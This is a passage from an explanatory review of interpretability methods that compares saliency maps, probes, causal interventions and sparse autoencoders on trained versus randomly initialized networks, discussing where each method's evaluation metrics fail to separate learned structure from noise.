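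The strongest activations also tend to stay influential. The paper considers two equally large groups of activations, one at least 10 times as strong as the other. It proves that random weights have at most about a 3% chance of letting the weak group outweigh a positive contribution from the strong one. So a map can keep pointing to the same regions even though the network's output has changed.

In some networks, even the output changes little when a layer is randomized. ResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the old ones. A map that changed completely would misrepresent such a network.

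These arguments explain why the similarity shouldn't fall to zero early in the cascade. They are a weaker defense of a map that stays similar after every layer is randomized, because no trained φ remains. They also apply more to the size of the values than to their signs, which random upper layers can easily flip.

### Why noise passes

A program could ignore both the network and the image and draw a new random number for each pixel. Its maps would explain nothing, but they would get an excellent score on the randomization check because the correlation between the map for the trained network and the map for the randomized network would be about zero.

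SSIM gives the same verdict. If windows A and B of two maps have the same average brightness, their SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the windows, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Suppose that both variances are 0.05 and C is 0.0009. Two faithful maps that share some structure, with a covariance of 0.02, get 0.41. Two noise maps have a covariance of about zero and get 0.009, which counts as better. Binder and colleagues proved that, if negative covariances are excluded, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM in absolute value.

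Running the program twice on the same network would show that its maps are random, since the two maps would differ. But the program could use the network's weights as the seed for its random numbers. It would then draw the same map for the same network every time, and a completely different map after even a small change to any weight. The map would depend on all the learned weights but still contain no information about how the network uses the image.

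Adding noise can also improve a bad method's score. Suppose a method returns the same picture for every network, so the correlation is 1. Adding fresh noise with three times the variance of the picture lowers the correlation to 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. This matters for real methods because the gradients of deep ReLU networks vary erratically from pixel to pixel, much like noise. Binder and colleagues think this is why some gradient methods score so well. They conclude that researchers should use the check only to decide whether randomization affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass. The published version of the paper (2023) adds that researchers who tune a method while measuring its score on the check may choose a noisier one.

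A check in the opposite direction can catch such noise. *Unifying VXAI* describes a test by Kindermans and colleagues that changes the input and the network together so that the network's behaviour stays the same. A good map should stay the same too, so any change counts against the method. The program that draws new numbers each time fails this test. The program that uses the weights as a seed also fails if the test changes any of the weights.

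### Attempts to repair the check

Anna Hedström and colleagues proposed two versions of the parameter check in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), and tested them in more detail in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Both versions can avoid randomizing from the top down, either by randomizing from the bottom up or by comparing only the trained network with a fully random one.

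The *smooth* version averages the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before the comparison, which cancels much of the noise in the maps. Similarity rose strongly for gradient methods and hardly at all for Guided Backpropagation, as one would expect if noise had made gradient methods look better on the check by lowering their similarity scores. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods only shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the gap.

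The *efficient* version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of each map into bins and calculates the entropy ξ, which is low if most values fall into a few bins and high if they are spread evenly. The score is the relative increase after all the weights become random:

score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, for example, the score is 0.5. An edge detector scores exactly 0 because its picture doesn't change, and pure noise scores about 0 because it is equally disordered both times. The original check catches only the edge detector.

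In the experiments, random maps ranked lower on the efficient version than on the original check, but GradCAM, SmoothGrad and a variant of LRP ranked slightly below them in some settings. Guided Backpropagation moved ahead of plain gradients and SmoothGrad. The efficient version also assumes that a faithful map becomes more complex when the network is random, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

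Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the checks. A reliable check should give stable scores and rankings when they disturb the input or the network slightly, and different ones when they disturb it a lot. All the reliability scores were between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, so none of the three checks is very reliable. At least one of the new versions scored higher than the original in all 16 settings, though often by less than the variation between runs. Every saliency method they tested changed at least somewhat under randomization, and they conclude that all of them pass if passing only requires the map to depend on the weights.

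### What the checks can still decide

Adebayo and colleagues could reply that they never meant the checks to pick the best method. They wrote that a user can reject a method if it ignores something that the task requires, and they hoped their paper would lead to better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise presents the parameter check as a minimum that even the most naive method should meet. Most critics accept this minimum. Binder and colleagues agree that changing the weights should change the explanation. Yona and Greenfeld also agree, but they suspect that the requirement is too weak to distinguish between the existing methods.

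A failure therefore rules out a method for tasks that need the sensitivity it lacks, provided that the similarity measure is sound and the images allow the map to change. One such task, from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), is detecting a bug that has reset some of a network's weights. Guided Backpropagation and related methods again did not respond to changes in the higher layers' weights, so they can't detect this bug in those layers.

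Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomization check, may still be useful for something else. The team trained a network on birds in front of a sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest, and it learned to tell them apart by the background. They then compared each method's maps with an ideal map that marked only the background. Guided Backpropagation had an SSIM of 0.58, nearly as high as the 0.62 for plain gradients, which pass the check. Random noise had an SSIM of almost exactly zero when the team compared it with the methods' maps. A bamboo forest is full of edges, so an edge detector might also get part of Guided Backpropagation's score.

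A pass rules out only the failure that the check looks for. In another experiment, the team mislabeled 10% of the training images and compared the maps of these images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, including plain gradients, so the maps would be of little help in finding the wrong labels. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, found a similar limit when they tested whether visualizations can reveal abnormal training, such as training that hides a backdoor in the network. The visualizations exposed starkly abnormal networks but often missed subtler problems. A network with random weights is an extreme case of abnormality, so passing a randomization check doesn't show that a method can detect subtler problems.

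## Can probes and causal tests find structure in an untrained network?

Researchers often use *probes* or causal tests to study what happens between a network's input and output. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept, such as whether a film review is positive, from a network's activations. A causal test changes some activations and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Both can score well on a network with random weights, because such a network keeps most of the information in its input, and a probe or a flexible causal test can learn the rest of the task by itself.

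### Where a probe's accuracy comes from

To train a probe, researchers run a network on labelled examples, record its activations and fit a classifier that predicts the labels from them. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the labels. This doesn't show that the network has learned the concept, because the probe may have learned it from the labelled examples.

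The information may also come directly from the input, because random weights scramble an input without erasing it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that different inputs to an untrained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely give different activations at every layer if the computer doesn't round the numbers. The word "dreadful" in a review therefore affects an untrained network's activations, and a probe can learn to recognize that effect.

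To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a meaningless task to compare with the real one. The real task was to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. In the *control task*, every word in the vocabulary gets one of these labels at random and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. No grammar can help with this, and the probe has to memorize the labels word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

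selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations for each label, got 97.2% on the real task but only 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. Shrinking the first probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points.

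Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe memorize.

Accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to control tasks for a similar reason. Its probing method got 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points less than on the real one, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared. Another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. If the activations clearly identify each word, a probe can easily learn even random labels.

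Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to test for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. On a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1, the average advantage was about 0.28 with the LLaMA model and 0.26 with the Qwen model.

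A control task randomizes the labels but doesn't change the trained network, so researchers have to randomize the network itself to find out whether training made a difference.

### Finding sentiment in random weights

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues gave BERT random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the words of each sentence and extracted the principal components, the directions in which the averages vary most. Several components correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative, at p < 0.05. A simple probe on the same activations also did better than chance on sentences it had not trained on.

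The correlations are the same kind of error as the active voxels in the salmon. The team deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons and doesn't expect the correlations to survive it. The probe's accuracy may be real, because the activations carry information about the words and some words reveal the sentiment. It would mislead only someone who took it as evidence that the network had learned about sentiment.

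To guard against this, Méloux and colleagues propose a hypothesis test that works for probes and for other methods:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as the probe's accuracy on new examples.
2. Run the method on the trained network and record the score, T.
3. Make B copies of the network with new random weights.
4. Run the whole method again on each copy, including the training of a new probe, and record the scores.
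5. Count how many copies score at least T, and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

The extra 1s keep the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen threshold. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one copy matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, so a result is significant at the usual 0.05 level only if the trained network outscores all 20.

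The team applied the test to three probing tasks, using 20 random copies. For sentiment, they used 1,000 sentences and the ordinary, trained BERT. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none significantly beat the probes on random networks. For parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on random networks, and the effects were much smaller than when the baseline was guessing.

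BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. With only 20 random networks, a single one that scores well by chance is enough to prevent significance, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. Sentiment is also an easy task for an untrained network, since a probe that recognizes a few words like "awful" can get many reviews right.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M, a small language model. The team randomized the main layers but kept the embeddings, the learned vectors that represent each word or piece of a word at the input. The embeddings alone contained a good deal of geographic information. By the final layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations ahead of the partly randomized ones, so the test can also detect a strong effect. Because the team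 kept the embeddings, this comparison shows that the later layers add something to them, which a comparison with a fully random network could not show.

### Testing a hypothesis by changing activations

Even a probe that passes shows only that information is present, and the network may not use it. In causal tests, researchers intervene on the network to try to find out whether it does.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it first adds the first two and stores the result in a certain group of activations. Given 2, 3 and 4, the network outputs 9. Given 5, 1 and 7, it outputs 13. The researcher runs it on 2, 3 and 4 again, but replaces the suspected activations with their values from the other run. If those activations store the first sum, the network now adds 6 (the sum of 5 and 1) and 4, and outputs 10. This replacement is called an *interchange intervention*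 or *activation patching*. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of replacements after which the network gives the output the hypothesis predicts.

This test is based on the idea of *causal abstraction*. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part. The algorithm then describes what the network does both in ordinary runs and under these interventions.

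A network may spread a variable over many units, so researchers often look for it in new coordinates. They use an *alignment map* φ, a reversible function that rewrites the activations h as an equally long list of numbers. They replace some of these numbers with those from another run, h′, and convert the list back:

new activations = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with some entries taken from φ(h′))

Distributed alignment search finds φ by repeatedly adjusting it to make the network's outputs after these replacements match the algorithm's as often as possible. Like a probe, φ is therefore trained on the right answers.

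### A flexible map can fit any algorithm

In most studies, φ is linear, which roughly means that it may rotate the activations but not bend them. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
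- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.

The proof relies on a map built with perfect knowledge of the inputs and the network. Because each input produces distinct activations, the map can work like a lookup table. It matches activations to the inputs they came from and returns activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

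The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so the evidence about untrained ones comes from experiments instead of directly from the theorem. In one task, a small network sees two pairs of short lists of numbers and has to say whether both pairs match or neither does, as opposed to only one matching. With a linear map, the accuracy for an algorithm that checks the two pairs separately dropped in the network's third layer. A researcher could have concluded that the network no longer stores these comparisons there. But with a non-linear map, the accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, which removed the evidence for that conclusion. The non-linear map also reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, in a task with only two possible answers.

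Sutter and colleagues then looked in Pythia language models of four sizes for a proposed algorithm for indirect object identification. In this task, a model given "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" should continue with "Anna". The algorithm checks whether the person acting in the second sentence is the first or the second of the two names, then outputs the other name. With random weights, all four models matched the algorithm perfectly under a non-linear map. After training, the two smallest models, which never learned the task, scored lower than this null result.

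In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model only began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's did.

Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive to address this by allowing only linear maps, but they can't justify the restriction formally, and there is good evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Linear maps also sometimes match the algorithm more accurately than the model solves the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

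Another reply is that a good map should work on new cases. The maps in the main experiments did work on sentences they had not trained on, but accuracy was low when the team used different names for training and testing, apparently because the map had learned how to handle particular names. A test with new names would catch many false explanations, but it is only useful if maps for a network that really uses the algorithm can pass it. Even the non-linear map stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first list in the equality task. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's size, since the information seems to be present in the activations.

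### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Limiting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could list and check a great many explanations for each. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

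There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check whether at least one input is 1, then exclude the case where both are. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either holds. These are different algorithms with the same outputs, so one might hope to find out which the network uses.

The team tried two common strategies. In the first, researchers look for a *circuit*, a subset of the units and connections that reproduces the network's outputs by itself, and then work out what each unit does. The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits. Together they had 45,543 consistent readings in terms of logical steps such as AND and OR, an average of about 536 per circuit. In the second, researchers start with an algorithm and use interchange interventions to look for its variables in the network. The team tested only two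 candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match one of them to the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including matches for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithm and network rose from 8 to about 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on more functions at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four functions. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers.

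These totals include explanations that describe the same algorithm but assign it to different units. Counting only distinct algorithms gives a smaller total, but still leaves at least two perfect candidates in the XOR network. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't leave a single candidate either, because several are about equally simple.

In practice, this may not matter. If several explanations all predict what the network will do and allow people to control it, they can use whichever is convenient. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable as long as researchers say what the explanation is for. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to predict how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs, because explanations that fit all the tests so far may give different predictions for those inputs. The study's networks are also tiny compared with a language model. The team acknowledges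 that the problem could disappear at a larger scale, but thinks that anyone who believes this should show why.

### Patching a direction that the network doesn't use

A causal test can also go wrong when the search is limited to a single direction in a trained network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that change the activations only along one direction v, an arrow of length one. To patch from run A into run B, researchers calculate

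patched activations = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) × v

If the output changes as expected, they may conclude that v is where the network stores the relevant information. A three-unit network shows why this can be wrong. It copies its input x into its first and third hidden units and leaves the middle one at 0, so h = (x, 0, x). Its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

which is x again. The third unit does all the work. The first contains x but has no effect on the output, and the middle one could affect the output but is always 0.

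Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as in the x = 5 run, although the patch doesn't change the third unit. Instead, the difference in the disconnected first unit leads the patch to activate the second unit, which is never active in an ordinary run.

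Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task with Anna and Tom. Earlier research had shown that the model passes along a signal about which name came first, and that a block of units in the eighth layer contributes very little to that signal. The team measured how far a patch shifted the model's output from the right name towards the wrong one. At 0%, the patch has no effect, and at 100%, the model on average no longer favors the right name.

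| Patch | Shift towards the wrong name |
|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% |
| One direction in the block, found by distributed alignment search | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% |

Replacing all the activations in the block slightly helped the model, but replacing them along one direction pushed it almost halfway to the wrong answer. Many such directions can exist because the block compresses 3,072 numbers into 768 before passing them on, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output.

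For comparison, the team ran the search in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. The signal has to pass through this stream. The direction they found there had an effect of 140.7%, and still 127.5% without its disconnected part. This result is a kind of positive control because it shows that the same search can find a direction that keeps its effect under the stricter test.

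Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include inventors of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as real facts about how the network represents information, and they argue that the test would reject good explanations. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the direction of the third unit is the right answer. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part from that direction, the patch had only 20% of its former effect and produced 1.8 instead of 5.

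That figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled after its disconnected part is removed. Wu and colleagues left what remained at its reduced length. Restoring it to length one, as the formula above requires, makes the output 5 again. The same happens with the misleading direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test therefore flags both directions or neither, depending on the calculation, and can't tell them apart in this example. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in so small a network, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles. GPT-2's block has up to 768 directions that affect its output, so the test could still tell directions apart there.

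Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in GPT-2's block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They read this as a failure to find anything, because their own studies often reach about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several parts of a model often share a signal, so a single part that moves the preference almost halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

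Both sides expect such directions to be common, but they disagree about whether a pathway that no ordinary input activates belongs in an explanation of the network. Which pathway a patch uses may not matter to someone who wants to control the model, but the −8% for the whole block is strong evidence that this direction doesn't explain how the model normally picks a name. The block could contain two signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that this would happen in so many places.

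### Too many explanations, or too flexible a search?

In the dead-salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues trace most of these problems to *non-identifiability*, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. In their small example, two units, A and B, each copy an input X that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one unit is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the outputs, as does one with only B or one with both. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable.

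More informative interventions help. If a researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0, so this result rules it out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result.

A simpler view is that the methods are too flexible. A large enough probe can memorize random labels, and a flexible enough map can make an untrained network appear to run any algorithm. On this view, researchers should use smaller probes and simpler maps, and test them on new cases.

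The simpler view explains the results on untrained networks well. Smaller probes were more selective, and linear maps removed most of the false matches in the Pythia models. The correlations in the untrained BERT came from running many tests without correction, so non-identifiability isn't needed to explain them. But excessive freedom can't explain the example with A and B, which has only four possible circuits, counting the empty one. It doesn't fully explain the misleading direction in GPT-2 either, since that search was linear and limited to one dimension. In both cases, the evidence was too weak to distinguish between the explanations.

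The two views also overlap. Méloux and colleagues count an overly flexible search as one source of non-identifiability, which they call underspecification, and recommend restricting the set of allowed explanations. For redundant pathways, as in the example with A and B, they recommend more varied interventions. The distinction is useful because the wrong remedy may not help. But the distinction is harder to apply to a large network, where nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the pathways.

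A comparison with random networks mainly helps detect false findings from a flexible search. It can't distinguish between the 85 circuits in the XOR network, because all of them reproduce the trained network perfectly and get the same score. Méloux and colleagues consider this comparison a low bar and suggest adding more demanding ones, such as randomizing only one block of the network or using a copy from partway through training. In the experiments on the largest Pythia model, a copy from before step 3,000 would work, since it has learned a good deal about language but can't yet do the task with the names. The most flexible map also fits that copy almost perfectly, while the linear map fits it much less well than it fits the finished model.

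## Do sparse autoencoder metrics separate learned features from random ones?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction stands for something the network has learned to recognize. Unlike a probe, an SAE produces its own candidate concepts, so researchers have no right answers to check them against and rely on indirect metrics. To test these metrics, they have trained SAEs on networks with random weights and replaced parts of SAEs with random numbers. Average auto-interpretability scores are often about the same for trained and random networks. Reconstruction and editing scores separate learned directions from random ones better, provided the random directions really are random.

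### How an SAE works

Let x be the n activations at one point in a network while it processes one token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. The SAE's *encoder* turns x into a longer list z, most of whose m entries are zero:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc and b_enc are trained weights, and f is a function that sets most entries to zero. The *decoder* then tries to rebuild x from the entries that are left:

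x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

Each d is a unit vector, and b_dec is a constant. A *latent* is one entry of this dictionary, with its direction and the pattern of inputs that activates it. The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many entries as x has dimensions. It is this large because of the *superposition hypothesis*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time.

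In the classic design, training minimizes the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes using many latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Newer designs control the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps only the k largest entries of z, BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold below which entries are set to zero.

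The SAE loss does not depend on how the network uses its activations. Suppose a network with two dimensions stores "French" along (1, 0) and "cooking" along (0, 1), and a French recipe produces the activations (3, 4). An SAE with those two directions reconstructs the activations perfectly with the entries 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. An SAE with the single direction (0.6, 0.8) also reconstructs them perfectly, with the entry 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If the training texts are mostly French recipes, the merged direction gives a lower loss, even though the network stores the two features separately.

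### Four ways to score an SAE

*Explained variance* measures the reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction gets 1, and an SAE that always returns the average gets 0.

For the *auto-interpretability score*, a language model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description, such as "legal terminology". A language model then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the latent. If half of the test passages activate it, random guessing gets an accuracy of about 0.5.

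*Sparse probing* tests whether one latent, or a few, can capture a known concept. For example, to test for a news topic, researchers find the latent whose average activation differs most between articles on that topic and other articles, then train a probe on that latent alone. Random guessing again scores 0.5.

*Causal editing* usually means a test called RAVEL. While a model processes the word "Paris", researchers replace some of the SAE's latents with their values for "Tokyo", using a trained mask to select which ones. After a good edit of the country, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the chosen attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. An edit that does nothing never changes the chosen attribute and always preserves the others, so it should score about (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5.

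A score near 0.5 is therefore close to worthless on three of these four metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs that includes versions of sparse probing and RAVEL.

### Bricken's control

The researchers who made SAEs popular also ran the first random-weights control on them. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the activations of the 512 neurons in a small one-layer transformer. They then did the same with a copy of the transformer whose weights were random.

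Many latents from the random copy responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others were active in seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues couldn't find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

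People who looked at individual latents could tell the trained model from the random one, but their judgement was informal, and the team invited readers to check it by looking at the latents. Nobody can read through a hundred thousand latents for every new SAE, so researchers turned to automatic scores, which needed their own control.

### Randomizing the network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) supplied one in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs, with 32 active latents at a time, on activations from the residual stream. Each model came in five versions:

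- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a model in which every weight matrix holds random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- a noise control, which is the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of the embedding each time a token occurs.

The last version removes any consistent link between a token and the activations it causes, so the auto-interpretability score should drop to chance there if it works at all.

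For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 latents and used the language model Llama 3.1 70B to describe them. In the main test, called *fuzzing*, they put special characters around certain tokens in a passage and used Llama to judge from the description whether these were the tokens that activate the latent. They scored the test by AUROC, the probability that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than a wrongly marked one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

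The noise control scored near chance, but the random networks scored far better than that, and about as well as the trained ones, across the range of model sizes. Results were similar in a second test, in which Llama judged whole passages instead of marked tokens. The random networks were also closer to the trained ones than to the noise control on reconstruction metrics such as explained variance. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text made no qualitative difference at the two model sizes where the team tried it.

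This comparison can't use one standard metric, which measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations, because a random network predicts text badly with or without the replacement.

The auto-interpretability score also failed to distinguish a weak SAE from the usual one. On the Pythia model with a billion parameters, Heap and colleagues trained a deliberately weak SAE, with only twice as many latents as x has dimensions and only four latents active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much worse than the usual SAE but got about the same auto-interpretability scores. The scores did fall sharply in the later layers when the researchers trained an SAE on only a million tokens.

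### Latents for single tokens

The random networks' latents are easy to describe because most of them are simple. In the paper's examples from the largest model before training, one latent responded to "papers", whether abrasive papers or a student's. Another responded to "trainers", and its top passages included tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Llama described this latent partly as "nouns denoting people who train others", which makes it look more like a concept than it is.

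To measure this, the team calculated how widely each latent spreads its activation over different tokens. If p_t is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. It tended to be lower in the random networks and did not rise this way.

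Entropy separated trained from random networks where the auto-interpretability score hadn't. It couldn't replace that score, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy. Ranking SAEs by entropy would therefore put noise near the top, much as random pictures did well on the randomization check for saliency maps. The trained model stood out because some of its latents had both high entropy and a high auto-interpretability score, meaning that they responded to many different tokens but a short description still covered them. In the random networks, the descriptions generally got worse as entropy rose.

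People who work with SAEs replied in much the same way. They argued that "active on this token" is the easiest hypothesis for a language model to write and apply, so single-token latents raise the average score whichever network they come from. Critics also pointed out that Anthropic had run the random-weights control in 2023, and that trained models have latents that would be unexpected in a random network, such as some that track a token's position in the text. A contributor to *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the result, summarized the researchers' replies as saying that the finding is valid but the scoring method partly explains it.

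This reply defends SAEs well but defends the score poorly. If latents for single tokens score as high as latents for abstract ideas, a high average can't show that an SAE has found any abstract ideas. A researcher who reports only the average has the same problem as the laboratory that counted only refusals of harmful prompts. The individual latents may still be excellent, and looking at the joint distribution of entropy and score, or reading a sample of the latents, would help to find out.

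### Why a random network has readable latents

The contributor to the online discussion wasn't surprised by the result, on the grounds that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. Heap and colleagues explored a version of this idea with toy models. Suppose that the input to a layer is already a sparse mixture,

x = Dz + ε

where z is a list with few large entries, the columns of D are directions and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

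Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the sparse list z is the same, so an SAE can still be trained to recover it. This is true whether the weights are random or trained. In a language model, the token "papers" always enters as the same list of numbers, and a random layer always turns the same input into the same output. Even random embeddings give each token its own consistent list. The noise control breaks the link between a token and its numbers, and the descriptions fail.

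The non-linear steps in real networks may also add sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed sparse mixtures, and plain noise with the same mean and variance, through a small random network. Before this step, SAEs needed far fewer latents to reconstruct the mixtures than the noise, but afterwards the difference was much smaller. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network. The team leaves open whether random transformers mainly preserve structure or mainly create it. The noise control's activations pass through the same kinds of non-linear steps, but its latents were still hard to describe, which suggests that sparsity from the network isn't enough for good descriptions.

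On this account, the SAEs worked correctly when they found readable latents in random networks. The latents describe regularities in the text that are still present in the network's activations, just as a probe could detect sentiment from the activations of an untrained BERT.

### A test with known answers

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with random positive weights. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so their settings matched the data. A true direction counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

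When all 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance and recovered 3 features. In a more realistic version, with a few common features and a long tail of rare ones, explained variance was about 71%. Three of the four designs recovered between 7% and 9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth, plain TopK, recovered 43%.

Explained variance is a poor guide to recovery here because an SAE can rebuild a list of 100 numbers from 3,200 directions in many ways, most of which don't use the true directions.

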